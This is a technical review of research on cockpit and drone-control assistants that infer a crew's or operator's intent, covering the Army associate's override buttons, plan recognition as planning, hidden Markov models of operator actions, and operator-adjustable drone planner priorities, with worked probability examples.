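Earlier associates gave crews no direct way to see or correct the software's estimate of their intent. To provide one, the Army's designers added four small illuminated buttons at the upper right of each pilot's instrument panel. The buttons showed in text the current phase of the mission and the most important task of the pilot, the copilot and the associate. If a task was wrong, the pilot could press its button to override it and enter another.

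The buttons let the crew state its intent explicitly, alongside the software's estimate. Miller, who later argued for named plays that operators call themselves, was already combining stated and inferred intent here. Pilots need to use the buttons only when the software is wrong. The design also avoids the difficulty that Flight 140's crew probably had with the land-mode button, because the small display where pilots enter a new task also shows which task is active.

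However, the text was so short that a pilot who saw "actions on contact" appear could tell that the software had changed its estimate, but not whether a sensor reading or the pilot's own sharp turn had caused the change. Pilots also had to notice when the text was wrong, at moments when they had good reason to be looking outside.

### What eight pilots thought of it

In February and March 1998, four two-pilot crews tested the associate in Boeing's full-mission simulator at Mesa, Arizona. Each pilot first had about 14 hours of classroom teaching and 11 hours of simulator training over two weeks. Each crew then flew 14 short scenarios and four full missions of 60 to 90 minutes, half of each with the associate and half without. People played the command post, the friendly artillery and the wingmen, and the crews chose their own tactics. The helicopter had the same advanced sensors, communications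 and targeting equipment with and without the associate.

Time and money limited what the developers could include. The Crew Intent Estimator worked for only one task, actions on contact, and the function for dividing tasks among the pilots and the automation was missing.

After the last full missions in each condition, the pilots answered questionnaires with scales from 1 to 5. They rated the associate's recognition of actions on contact at 4.15 on average, where 4 meant that it "frequently" triggered the task when it was appropriate. They rated how often it triggered the task when the crew meant to continue past the threat at 2.40 on average, between "seldom" and "now and then". The pilots found the four buttons useful, with averages from 4.0 to 4.4, although some complained of too little training in using them.

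The pilots' perceived workload on the TLX, a standard questionnaire, fell from 57 points without the associate to 46 with it, a statistically significant difference. Their ratings of mental demand, physical demand, time pressure and effort all fell, but their TLX ratings of their own performance did not change significantly. They separately rated their effectiveness at four kinds of mission task a little over half a point higher with the associate.

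These figures show that the pilots liked the system, but they are much weaker evidence of whether it recognised their intent. A rating of 4.15 reflects the pilots' impression of frequency and doesn't translate into a percentage of correct estimates. Pilots may also have missed errors that didn't affect anything they were looking at. Miller and Hannen had not finished analysing the objective performance data when they published.

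The recognition score is an impression, and it does not measure the estimator alone. The pilots rated whether the task started when either their intent or the mission context called for it, and a sensor detection could start actions on contact without any inference about the crew. Some of the successes may therefore have come from the sensors. Threats that only the crew had noticed would have been the most informative cases, but the published ratings do not separate them.

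The workload result is even harder to credit to intent estimation, because the associate also combined sensor data into one picture, assessed the battlefield and ran six planners that suggested routes, sensor settings and attacks. Testing the estimator would need a third condition, in which everything else worked but the task list changed only when a sensor or a pilot changed it explicitly. Only one task in the whole mission was estimated, so the estimator could have contributed very little to the 11-point difference.

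The best evidence of acceptance is that all eight pilots left every display-management function on, even though they reported occasionally having to correct the displays. A settings page let them switch off any of these functions before or during the full missions. Miller and Hannen suggest that pilots tolerated the mistakes because the software was predictable and its estimate was visible. That is plausible, though eight people who have just spent two weeks learning a system may be more patient with it than a squadron would be.

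The developers still had to fix false triggering before the flight demonstration, which the Army planned to begin in July 1998. They wanted the software to better distinguish actions on contact from a deliberate attack. The two are easy to confuse because a crew that has come to attack a target manoeuvres, points its weapons and uses the radio much as a surprised crew does. They differ in what the pilots intended before they met the enemy, and a template of the pilots' latest actions contains little evidence of that.

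### A third crew member in Munich

Researchers at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, a German armed forces university, have developed cockpit assistants for more than two decades and tested them in simulators and real flight, according to the university's *Operator/Pilot Assistance* page. Much of their recent work concerns a transport helicopter that travels with several drones. One pilot flies while the other, the commander, plans the mission and sends the drones ahead to check the route. The commander therefore has to keep track of events in several places at once.

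*Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews* (Brand and Schulte, 2021) describes an associate built for this crew that acts as a restrained third member. It does nothing as long as the crew is coping. If the pilots are neglecting the most important task, it draws their attention to it. If they have too much to do, it simplifies the situation, for example by offering a solution they can accept with one button. It takes over a task only as a last resort, when the crew cannot manage and the consequences of failure would be too serious.

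The software decides when to step in by comparing the mission plan with the crew's activity. It breaks the plan into elementary tasks, each with an expected time. It then infers what each pilot is doing from eye movements, control inputs and speech, and marks completed tasks. A task that is due but not done counts as neglected. The software also estimates how heavily each combination of tasks will load the pilots' sight, hearing, thinking and responses, so that it can predict overload.

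In one simulated mission, the commander was busy with one drone's reconnaissance and forgot to send another to check the next leg of the route. The associate predicted an overload and had the mission planner propose the missing task. Because the matter was urgent, the associate also accepted the proposal itself. In another mission, a pilot was taking off in a heavily loaded helicopter with enemy troops approaching and had not yet done the after-take-off checklist, which switches on the helicopter's electronic defences. The associate completed the checklist. Both pilots rated the help favourably.

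Trained military helicopter pilots reviewed 45 such interventions with the researchers. The pilots found 87% of the interventions useful and felt supported by 84%, but clearly understood which kind of help the software was giving in only 78%. Brand and Schulte report that the associate prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for instance by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. The pilots did not fly the same missions without the associate for comparison. Brand and Schulte call the study exploratory because the sample was small and such complex missions are difficult to repeat exactly.

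The associate infers what the pilots are doing, but it takes their goals from the plan. That is reasonable for landing gear, since no crew wants to land with the gear up. It is less safe for a route. Suppose the commander had left the next leg unchecked because he had just decided not to fly it. The activity would look the same as forgetting, and the associate would send a drone along a route that the helicopter was about to abandon. McCoy and Boys described this ambiguity, and the associate's design settles it in advance by treating the pilot's behaviour as a mistake.

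Künzel and Schulte (2023), in *Concept of a Goal and Plan Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance*, addressed the problem for the same kind of helicopter mission. When the situation changes unexpectedly, the prepared plan is no longer useful, and an assistant that depends on it cannot help. The software then has to infer the crew's new goal, which their design does without a stored template for every way of pursuing it.

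### Recognising a goal by planning for it

The method is called plan recognition as planning. For each goal the crew might have, a planner works out how a sensible crew would pursue it from the current situation. The software then checks which goal makes the observed action most sensible. Designers still have to list the possible goals, describe what each action does and assign it a penalty, but the planner produces the plans. If a bridge is down or a new missile battery appears, it plans around the obstacle, whereas a template written before the mission would be out of date.

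Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), gave the method a probabilistic form. An earlier version of theirs had accepted a goal only if the observed actions belonged to a best possible plan for it. One unnecessary detour could then rule out every goal on the list, including the right one. The newer version runs the planner twice for each goal, once to find the cheapest plan that includes the observed action and once to find the cheapest plan that omits it. The difference in cost determines how likely the action is if the person has that goal:

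Δ = cost of the cheapest plan with the action − cost of the cheapest plan without it

P(action | goal) = 1 / (1 + exp(β · Δ))

This is the noisy-choice model again, with the two options of taking the action or avoiding it. If the action makes no difference to the cost, its probability is one half. The probability falls towards zero as the action becomes more wasteful and rises towards one as it becomes more useful, at a rate set by the slope β.

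Suppose a helicopter on its way to a landing zone turns towards a ridge, and the crew has either kept its original goal or decided to engage a threat beyond the ridge. Measure cost in minutes and set β to 0.5. If the goal is still the landing zone, the cheapest plan with the turn takes 4 minutes longer than the cheapest plan without it, so Δ is 4. If the goal is to engage the threat, the turn saves 3 minutes and Δ is −3. The formula gives:

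P(turn | landing zone) = 1 / (1 + exp(2)) ≈ 0.12

P(turn | engage) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.5)) ≈ 0.82

With equal prior probabilities, Bayes' rule divides the second figure by the sum of the two:

P(engage | turn) = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.12) ≈ 0.87

The probability that the crew intends to engage depends on the priors and β as well as the turn. If the crew took off with orders to go to the landing zone, equal priors are hard to defend. With a prior of 0.9 for the landing zone, the same turn raises the probability of engaging only from 0.10 to about 0.43. With equal priors, doubling β to 1 raises the result from 0.87 to 0.98. A designer can't determine from the turn alone which β is right for a tired crew under fire.

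The list of goals matters just as much. Suppose the crew might also be using the ridge as cover to escape, and the turn saves 3 minutes for that goal too. If the three goals start out equally probable, engaging and escaping each get a probability of about 0.47 and the landing zone gets 0.07. If the designers had left escape off the list, the software would have reported an attack with 87% confidence even if the crew was escaping.

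The software needs to calculate the best plan without the action, and not just measure how far the action takes the crew out of its way, because an action that causes no detour can still be weak evidence of a destination. Suppose two valleys lead equally fast to the landing zone, but only the left one leads quickly to a hospital. Turning left causes no delay for either destination. Avoiding the left turn would delay only a crew bound for the hospital, so the turn favours the hospital. Ramírez and Geffner make the same point with a figure moving on a grid.

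The formula considers only the best plan that includes the observed action and the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one includes the action, the formula gives the action a probability of one half, whereas counting all four plans would give a quarter. Ramírez and Geffner accept this error because the sum over all plans is difficult to compute, and because it matters little when one plan is clearly better than the rest.

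Planning twice for every goal also takes time. In one of their tests, the software observed blocks being stacked and had to infer which of 20 words they would spell, which meant solving 40 planning problems. A planner that guaranteed an optimal plan took 20 to 35 minutes on average. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took 53 seconds. With every action visible, the slow planner always placed the true goal among the most probable ones, and the fast planner did so in 73% of cases. With only a tenth of the actions visible, the fast planner never did. It performed much better in other tests, including one on computer intrusions where it identified the right goal among 15 in about 4 to 6 seconds. These times come from a 2010 computer, but the trade-off remains. A helicopter crew under fire cannot wait for the optimal plan, and a poor plan distorts the comparison between each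 goal's two plans, on which the inference depends.

A mission also breaks two of the method's original assumptions, that every action has a predictable result and that both the person and the software know the full starting situation. Künzel and Schulte therefore use a partially observable Markov decision process, a model for choosing a series of actions when their effects are uncertain and some of the situation is hidden. For example, a crew might take a longer route because it suspects an air-defence system it cannot see. The original method would treat this as a wasteful detour, but a model that includes the crew's uncertainty can treat it as sensible.

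Human behaviour also makes goals harder to recognise. Ramírez and Geffner took their test observations from computer-generated plans. *Investigating the Combination of Planning-Based and Data-Driven Methods for Goal Recognition* found that two leading planning-based methods had trouble recognising the goals of human subjects in a real-world setting. Researchers had previously evaluated those methods only in artificial settings with perfectly rational agents. Trained military pilots probably come closer to perfect rationality than most people, because procedures constrain them. But they depart from procedure most in new situations, when the assistant most needs to infer their goal.

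### From concept to cockpit tests

Künzel and Schulte's 2023 design was a concept that they had yet to test in experiments. They described the system for tactical helicopter missions further in *Plan and Goal Recognition System for Adaptive Pilot Assistance* (2024) and presented an evaluation of it at a conference in Gothenburg in June 2025, according to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *Publikationen* list. That year, Künzel and other colleagues also presented a spoken-language approach to helicopter assistance built on a large language model, which could give crews another way to tell an assistant what they want.

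*FRICO* (Jamakatel, Morchedi and Kiam, 2023) describes a related assistant from the same university. The assistant, whose name is short for "friendly cockpit", helps amateur pilots who fly ultralight aircraft alone, often with much less training than military or airline crews. One module combines eye tracking with control inputs to identify the pilot's individual actions. A second looks for the shortest plan that would explain those actions, and a third can then produce instructions for the pilot.

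Both the recognition and the instructions use a hierarchy of tasks based on pilots' manuals. "Land the aircraft", for instance, consists of preparing the landing and carrying it out. Preparing it includes reducing the throttle, maintaining airspeed, lowering the flaps and lining up with the runway. If FRICO detects a pilot reducing the throttle and lowering the flaps, it can work up the hierarchy to the probable goal, landing, and then back down to the remaining steps. The hierarchy narrows the search because the software considers only plans that follow the manual's structure. But it also makes it harder for FRICO to interpret the pilots it most needs to help, inexperienced ones who do things in an odd order.

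Jamakatel, Bercher and colleagues argue in *Towards Intelligent Companion Systems in General Aviation* (2023) that an assistant of this kind needs an accurate and continuous understanding of the pilot's intention to give relevant guidance. Jamakatel and Kiam, in *Generation and Communication of Strategic Plans at Different Levels of Abstraction* (2024), had five people handle a take-off, a landing, an engine fire and an electrical fire in a simulator. FRICO displayed instructions that the pilots could expand into smaller steps. The planner produced the instructions within 10 milliseconds, and the participants rated their helpfulness at 4.4 out of 5. The experimenters assigned each mission, so the software did not have to infer the pilot's goal. The results therefore support the way FRICO explains a plan but do not show how often it would choose the right one.

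FRICO was part of MOREALIS, a four-year project to develop an emergency assistant that monitors the pilot and the aircraft. The project ended on 28 May 2025 with a demonstration of the cockpit prototype. According to the University of the Bundeswehr Munich's *MOREALIS closing event* (2025), the university's contribution included plan and goal recognition, a dialogue system and software to manage when the assistant should intervene. The dialogue system lets FRICO get some of the context directly from the pilot when gaze and control inputs leave it unclear.

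An assistant that recognises the crew's goal must still decide whether to help. Shen, Hu and Zhang, in *Proactive Assistance Agent with Online Goal Recognition* (2026), observe that researchers have studied goal recognition widely but have paid little attention to connecting it with decisions about when and how to assist. An estimated probability of 0.87 that a helicopter crew means to engage may justify showing the weapons page, which a pilot can dismiss in a second. The same estimate may not justify sending a drone ahead to scout an attack position, since a drone in the wrong place can reveal where the helicopter is going.

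Assistants that do less inference have meanwhile been tested in flight. In May 2025, four test pilots flew a four-seat light aircraft in north-eastern Italy with DARWIN, a digital co-pilot designed to reduce workload, and dealt with simulated emergencies. DLR's *Flight Trials with AI-Based Digital Co-Pilot Successfully Conducted* describes these flights as the project's first series of crewed trials.

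## Inferring an operator's aims from actions at the control station

The helicopter assistants relied on designers who could write down in advance what a crew does and why. An operator who directs several drones from a desk may have a job too new for such procedures, but every click leaves a record. At the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Boussemart, Cummings and colleagues (2011) trained models on such records from a simulator in which one person runs several kinds of uncrewed vehicle. The models, described in *Supervised vs Unsupervised Learning for Operator State Modeling in Unmanned Vehicle Settings*, find recurring patterns in an operator's work.

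### From clicks to hidden states

The data came from 49 people who each supervised a team of uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles for ten minutes. High-altitude aircraft identified unknown targets. Medium-altitude aircraft or underwater vehicles then visited those targets, and the operator searched the camera images for a particular object. After each search, a planner sent the vehicle to another target, though not always the best one, and the operator could overrule it. Threat areas kept appearing on the map, so the operator also had to redirect vehicles or add waypoints to avoid them.

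Each person produced about 71 recorded events, for a total of about 3,500. The software first sorted these by type of vehicle and type of action, so that a click on the screen became "add a waypoint for a medium-altitude aircraft" or "start a camera search with an underwater vehicle".

The researchers then fitted a hidden Markov model to the sorted events. The model assumes that at each step the operator is in one of several states that nobody can observe directly. The transition probability aᵢⱼ is the chance that an operator in state i will be in state j at the next step. The observation probability bⱼ(o) is the chance that an operator in state j produces event o. In the basic version, the current event and the next state both depend only on the current state.

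To see how this predicts an action, take two states, planning routes and searching camera pictures, with invented numbers. After the latest click, the software gives planning a probability of 0.8 and searching 0.2. An operator who is planning continues to plan with probability 0.6, and one who is searching goes back to planning with probability 0.7. The chance that the operator will be planning at the next step is:

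P(planning next) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.62

If operators add a waypoint in half of their planning steps and a tenth of their searching steps, then:

P(waypoint next) = 0.62 × 0.5 + 0.38 × 0.1 ≈ 0.35

The software repeats this for every kind of event and ranks them. If the operator does add a waypoint, Bayes' rule raises the probability of planning from 0.62 to 0.89, and the software uses the new probability to predict the next step.

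### Predicting the next action and flagging odd ones

In the doctoral thesis *Predictive Models of Procedural Human Supervisory Control Behavior*, Boussemart (2011) tested these predictions on 48 of the simulator sessions. Each prediction scored 100 if the operator's next action was the model's first choice, 90 if it was the second, and so on down to 50 if it was not among the first five. The best model averaged 83.01. A model would also score about 83 if its first choice was right in two-thirds of cases and the operator's action was not among its first five choices in the rest, so the score is not the percentage of correct predictions. Random guessing would average at least 56, because there were at most 24 kinds of event and the operator's action would sometimes be among the first five guesses.

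A similar model scored 88.11 on a planning task in which ten students matched missiles to missions and nothing changed while they worked. Boussemart attributes the difference in scores to the changing situation in the vehicle simulator. That explanation is likely, although the two tasks also had different participants and interfaces.

The basic model handles time poorly. It assumes that the chance of leaving a state is the same at every step, which makes the shortest stay the most likely, but a camera search takes a while. Boussemart therefore also trained hidden semi-Markov models, which learn how long each state tends to last. In the chosen model, planning states lasted about 8 seconds on average and camera searches about 25. This model scored about 3.5 points lower than the basic one at ranking the next action, because it had more parameters to learn from the same data. But it could detect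 when an operator spent unusually long on an expected activity.

The same calculations give the probability of a whole series of actions. When an operator's recent actions become much less probable than those the model learned from, the software can alert someone. Castonia (2010), in *The design of a HSMM-based operator state monitoring display*, tested such alerts with people who each oversaw a small team of operators. When alerts came one at a time, the display helped them decide more accurately, respond faster and intervene wrongly less often. When several came at once, the display still reduced wrong interventions but did not make decisions more accurate or faster overall. Boussemart suspects that people became reluctant to step in without an alert, and reports that some found the display hard to understand.

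### Training with and without labels

The transition and observation probabilities have to come from data. In supervised training, a person labels each recorded event with the state they think the operator was in. The software then estimates the probabilities by counting. If 30 of 100 events labelled "monitoring" come just before one labelled "navigation", that transition gets a probability of 0.3.

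Unsupervised training uses no labels. The standard method, the Baum–Welch algorithm, starts with arbitrary probabilities, uses them to estimate how likely each state was at each step, and recalculates the probabilities from those estimates. It repeats these steps until the fit stops improving. It can get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall, so researchers run it from many random starting points.

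Somebody still has to choose the number of states. More states always allow a closer fit to the training data, but some of that fit is to accidents in the data. Boussemart and colleagues therefore used the Bayesian information criterion, which penalises extra complexity:

BIC = −2 log(L) + P log(K)

L is the probability that the model gives to the training data, P is the number of probabilities the model has to learn, and K is the number of observations. The model with the lowest value is selected. Among models with 2 to 15 states, that was one with four.

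For the supervised models, Boussemart and colleagues could not ask experts to label the data because nobody yet did this job professionally. Instead, they derived four labels from an analysis of the task: normal navigation, monitoring, camera search and steering around threats in advance. The labels covered about 80% of the training sequences, and the researchers dropped the events that did not fit. They also tried "smooth" supervised training, which keeps every probability above zero because a zero would permanently rule out an event.

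They trained each model on 46 people and tested it on the other three, then repeated this with other splits. They scored each model by its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the three people did.

| Training method | Score on unseen people | Work involved |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupervised | Best | About 20 rounds of computation, no labelling |
| Smooth supervised | Slightly better than classic | About 30 rounds, labelling and much tuning by trial and error |
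| Classic supervised | Worst | One round of counting after the labelling |

Boussemart and colleagues published the scores as curves, which show the order clearly but not the exact margins. They attribute the result to the labels, which are guesses because nobody can see what an operator is thinking. Supervised training builds those guesses into the model. For example, operators had to use a high-altitude aircraft before they could send a medium-altitude one to an unknown target, yet neither supervised model had a separate state for the high-altitude aircraft. The unsupervised model had one separate state for the two uncommon activities, which were using high-altitude aircraft and searching with underwater vehicles' cameras.

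Boussemart and colleagues accept that better labels might have changed the result. The test also suited unsupervised training, because the score measures how probable a model makes the recorded actions, and unsupervised training maximizes that probability. Supervised training has to fit the labels as well. The comparison is therefore good evidence that unsupervised models predict actions better, but it doesn't show that they find the operator's aims. Cummings, Las Fargeas and colleagues (2009) had reached the same conclusion in a conference version of the work, *Comparing Learning Techniques for Hidden Markov Models of Human Supervisory Control Behavior*, and Boussemart repeated the comparison on the same simulator data, so neither is an independent confirmation.

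### What a hidden state means

Researchers assign meanings to hidden states, which are statistical patterns. The algorithm finds events that tend to occur together or follow one another, and a person names each state after looking at its most common events. In the missile-planning task, one state produced the event "browse a group of data" 91% of the time, so Boussemart named the state after that event. A second state got the same name because people nearly always browsed at least twice in a row, and the model needed two states to represent that.

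The number of states also depends on the modelling choices. The published comparison found four in the vehicle simulator data. The thesis found eight in almost the same data, and five when it took timing into account. Each model summarises the operators' clicks differently, so its number of states can't be read as the number of states of mind an operator had during those ten minutes.

Most of these states also describe activities, such as planning a route for an underwater vehicle, rather than the aims behind them. For remotely operated robots, *I See What You Want* (2026) predicts the operator's current action separately from the mission it serves, so that researchers can check each prediction.

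An unusual action may also be the right one in a new situation. If a commander radios that a truck now matters more than the rest of the valley, a good operator will abandon a half-finished search and gather the drones around the truck. A model trained on ordinary searches will assign those actions a low probability. Boussemart accepts that an alert means the behaviour differs from the training data, not that it is improper, and that a person has to judge whether it matters.

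### When the operator's aim changes

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) describes a woman who walks down a street, stops, and runs back the way she came. She may be taking an erratic route to the same place, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished one errand and started another. Software that assumes a single goal has to explain the whole walk with one destination. A hidden Markov model can allow for a change of goal if its hidden states are goals and its transition probabilities give the chance of switching between them.

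In the earlier example with two goals, two search commands raised the probability of "find new targets" to 0.90. Suppose the operator now starts giving commands to track a target. Such a command has probability 0.2 under "find new targets" and 0.6 under "track known targets". If the goal cannot change, the first tracking command gives:

P(find) = (0.90 × 0.2) / (0.90 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.6) = 0.75

A second one brings it down to 0.50. Now suppose that before each command there is a 10% chance that the operator has switched to the other goal. The software first adjusts its estimate for a possible switch, then takes the command into account:

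P(find before the command) = 0.90 × 0.9 + 0.10 × 0.1 = 0.82

P(find after the command) = (0.82 × 0.2) / (0.82 × 0.2 + 0.18 × 0.6) ≈ 0.60

| Probability of "find new targets" | Goal cannot change | 10% chance of switching |
|---|---|---|
| Before any tracking command | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| After one | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| After two | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Suppose both models start by treating searching and tracking as equally likely, and the operator then issues ten search commands. In the fixed-goal model, it takes ten tracking commands to bring the probability that the operator is searching back to one half. In the switching model, that probability never rises above about 0.95, because the operator might have just changed goals, and two tracking commands lower it to 0.37.

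However, the switching model also reacts more to stray actions. Suppose the operator still wants to find new targets but gives one tracking command by mistake after those ten search commands. The fixed-goal model's probability for the search goal hardly changes, while the switching model's falls from 0.95 to 0.67. If the software reassigns drones whenever the probability drops below 0.7, that mistake will take them off the search.

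The right balance depends on how often operators change their aims. A 10% chance of change per command means an aim lasts ten commands on average, or about a minute and a half at the pace of the MIT participants. With a 1% chance, the two tracking commands in the table would give 0.73 and 0.47, close to the fixed-goal model. With a 50% chance, the software would base its estimate on the latest command alone. Baker and colleagues treat a simple rule based on a person's latest movements as the extreme case of a model with changing goals.

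*A Bayesian-Based Approach to Human Operator Intent Recognition* (2021) extends the calculation to any number of goals for a remotely driven robot. The goal stays the same with probability 1 − Δ, and the other goals share the remaining Δ equally:

P(switch to a particular other goal) = Δ / (N − 1)

Here N is the number of goals. Assuming a constant Δ is crude, since an operator's aim is much more likely to change just after a radio message than during a quiet stretch. If the operator could state the new priority directly, there would be no need to infer it. Robotics researchers still face the same trade-off. *GUIDER 2.0* (2026) calls for estimates that stay steady through brief variations in an operator's movements but change quickly when the operator heads for something else.

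Allowing for a change of aim does not help if the new aim is missing from the system's list. *Learning to Share Autonomy Across Repeated Interaction* (2021) describes a robot arm whose list included a notepad and a roll of tape but not a drawer beside the notepad. When a person steered the arm towards the drawer, the robot assigned a high probability to the notepad being the person's goal. It pulled the arm that way and did not give back control, much as Flight 140's autopilot worked against its crew. Allowing for a change of aim would only have let the robot switch between the notepad and the tape. The paper's method learns new tasks from repeated interactions, and after six of them the robot could help with the drawer.

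### Hidden Markov models in the cockpit

A European project called A-PiMod cited Flight 140 in arguing for a cockpit in which the crew and the automation adapt to each other. According to the *Final Report Summary* on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, the software inferred each pilot's intentions, meaning the tasks the pilot was carrying out, and compared them with the tasks assigned to that pilot. A mismatch suggested that the pilot had misunderstood the situation. The software also proposed how to divide tasks between the pilots and the automation, and the pilots could change the division on a tablet.

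The project's researchers trained a hidden Markov model on recordings of simulator flights by professional airline crews. An expert had labelled the recordings with eight tasks, such as setting the flaps, changing altitude, and monitoring when nothing else was going on. On two held-out scenarios, the model's most probable task differed from the expert's label in 0.69% of cases, or 0.39% excluding monitoring.

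Supervised training worked well here because an observer can see most of these tasks. A pilot who moves the flap lever is setting the flaps, so labelling the task takes little guesswork and the model has little left to infer. But recognising that a pilot is changing altitude does not show why the pilot wants to. The test was also small, with only two scenarios.

Thirteen pilots tried the wider A-PiMod system in two rounds of evaluation and considered it helpful. CORDIS also gives the project's estimate that its approach would reduce the accident rate by 43%, but this projection covers the whole design, so it is weak evidence of the value of recognising intentions.

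*Development and Implementation of a Pilot Intent Recognition Model* describes a model that scores a pilot's actions against standard sequences, so it does not need many labelled flights, which are expensive. The paper reports high accuracy for five flight tasks on a simulated panel of 46 buttons, including when the ten participants interrupted a sequence or performed it abnormally.

Inferring a pilot's intent from the aircraft's movement is harder. In *Intent Recognition on Fixed-Wing Aircraft*, an undergraduate thesis at Georgia Tech, Grace (2021) built a library of steady flight conditions, such as level flight or a constant turn, and of manoeuvres that connect them. Each steady condition had one hidden state, and each second of a manoeuvre had its own. The observations were the aircraft's speed, angles and rates of rotation. The Viterbi algorithm then found the most probable sequence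 of states for a whole flight.

Grace first tested the method on six simulated flights, made by joining pieces from the library and adding random noise. It recognised most of what the aircraft was doing, though it confused similar manoeuvres and tended to detect them late. Two people then flew 15 trials each, following a "ghost plane" along a marked path. The path gave Grace a record of what each pilot was trying to do, which studies of intent usually lack.

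The model misidentified many of the intended manoeuvres. Its states matched the aircraft's actual movement, but that movement was a poor guide to the pilots' intent because they often overcorrected while trying to stay on the path. Grace concludes that the experiment did not show that the algorithm could recognise the pilots' intentions. The library described well-flown manoeuvres, so a clumsy attempt at one could look like a good example of another. A model of how people stray from their intended path might have helped. The algorithm also ran after each flight, with the whole recording available, whereas an assistant used in flight would have to identify a manoeuvre before it ended.

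### Recording a rescue operator at several levels

Clicks and aircraft movements are low-level evidence from which the researcher has to infer the operator's aim. *Towards Intent-Aware Human-Robot Teaming* (Prem Maben, Jena and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulation platform for search and rescue that organises the record by level from the start. One operator works with a drone and a ground vehicle. The platform logs commands, camera choices, sensor use, route commitments, changes in the level of automation and the state of the vehicles.

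The researchers sort what the operator perceives, decides and does into six levels. The highest is the operator's understanding of the situation, followed by the goals, the trade-offs among them, general plans, and two levels of practical control such as steering and braking. In their example, the operator finds a survivor and drives the ground vehicle towards them, but debris blocks the way. The operator backs away with the joystick, decides to save time by not using the drone, and picks another route. After looking at the debris through the camera, the operator puts stability ahead of speed and steers around it.

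A log of joystick movements alone would show a vehicle reversing and then taking a slower route. The levels also show that the goal stayed the same while the priorities changed, and software needs this distinction to offer the right help. But no click directly records a decision to favour stability, so a person or program still has to infer it from the lower levels.

The simulator, the logging and the framework for sorting actions into levels already exist. Prem Maben and colleagues say the platform can infer intent in real time through this framework, but they demonstrate this with a breakdown of a single example mission and do not report its accuracy. They are still working on the Bayesian part, which would assign probabilities to the operator's possible intentions and update them as new actions arrive. They also plan to have the drone help the operator based on those estimates, and to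 use the system with real vehicles.

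## Operators who reset a drone planner's priorities during a mission

Software has less to infer if the operator can change its priorities directly. Mary Cummings, who had worked on the MIT models of operators' clicks, also helped test this approach. In *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) compared operators who could change a planner's priorities during a simulated mission with operators whose planner had fixed priorities.

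The idea of letting operators reset the planner's priorities came partly from complaints in an earlier experiment on the same simulator. Participants in that experiment could not change how the planner scored its plans, which frustrated about 35% of them. One wrote that the automation "doesn't have same priorities I do", according to Clare's (2010) master's thesis, *Dynamic Human-Computer Collaboration in Real-time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling*, where the later experiment first appeared.

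### Four vehicles that bid for tasks

The simulator, OPS-USERS, put one person in charge of a fixed-wing drone, a helicopter drone, an uncrewed boat and an armed fixed-wing drone. The first three searched for tanks and boats and followed the ones they found. The armed drone could attack a hostile target once another vehicle was tracking it. Only the operator could classify targets as friendly, hostile or unknown, and approve weapon launches. The operator could also mark areas to search, but could not assign tasks to particular vehicles.

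The vehicles divided up the tasks by bidding, using the consensus-based bundle algorithm. Each vehicle picks the tasks that would add most to the score of its own plan and bids the amount each would add. Suppose searching a bay would add 0.6 to the helicopter's score and 0.4 to the boat's. When the vehicles compare bids, the helicopter wins the bay and the boat picks another task. The vehicles keep picking tasks and comparing bids until no two of them claim the same task.

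Cummings, How and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Human–Automation Collaboration in Decentralized Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Control* that the vehicles need only one another's bids, not one another's positions, to divide the tasks. Four vehicles could divide ten tasks in less than a second and carry on with their plans if the link to the ground station failed. Refuelling was a hard constraint, so a vehicle could not stay out until its tank was empty, however high the score for doing so. The same paper reports that human guidance improved the system's performance by up to 50%, though it did not significantly help with tasks that needed fast, precise calculation.

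Because every bid depends on the scoring formula, an operator who changes the formula redirects all four vehicles at once. When the planner found a schedule at least 5% better than the current one, a button flashed green and a sound played. Pressing the button opened a screen that compared the two schedules. The operator could accept the new one, reject it, or drag in a task to see what would happen if the vehicles had to do it. The screen also showed the priority settings to operators who could adjust them.

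### Five quantities and a weight of zero

The original planner tried to assign as many tasks as possible, giving more weight to high-priority ones, and to keep switching times short. The adjustable version scored plans on five quantities instead.

| Quantity | What the vehicles did when the operator selected it |
|---|---|
| Area coverage | Explored unsearched areas on their own, ignoring the operator's search tasks and leaving known targets |
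| Search and loiter tasks | Searched the areas the operator had marked; the armed drone circled at marked points |
| Target tracking | Followed as many known targets as possible |
| Hostile destruction | Sent the armed drone to attack hostile targets that another vehicle was tracking |
| Fuel efficiency | Travelled more slowly and refuelled less often |

A selected quantity had a weight of 1.0 and an unselected one had 0.05, except for hostile destruction, which dropped to 0 when unselected. Clare chose the weights after pilot tests, aiming to make the vehicles behave as people expected. The team used on-off buttons instead of sliders because people who adjust a number tend to stay too close to its starting value, an effect called anchoring.

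An example with invented scores shows what the weights do. Plan A searches widely, while Plan B keeps most of the vehicles on known targets. Plan C is like Plan A, except that one drone stays near a hostile target so the armed drone can attack it. The other two quantities are the same for all three plans, so they can be left out.

| Plan | Area covered | Targets tracked | Hostile targets attacked |
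|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| C | 0.76 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

If the operator selects only area coverage, the totals are:

A = 1.0 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.20 + 0 × 0 = 0.81

B = 1.0 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.80 + 0 × 0 = 0.44

C = 1.0 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.40 + 0 × 1.00 = 0.78

Plan A scores highest. If the operator selects only target tracking, the totals become 0.24, 0.82 and 0.44, and B scores highest. With both selected, the totals are 1.00, 1.20 and 1.16, and B is narrowly ahead.

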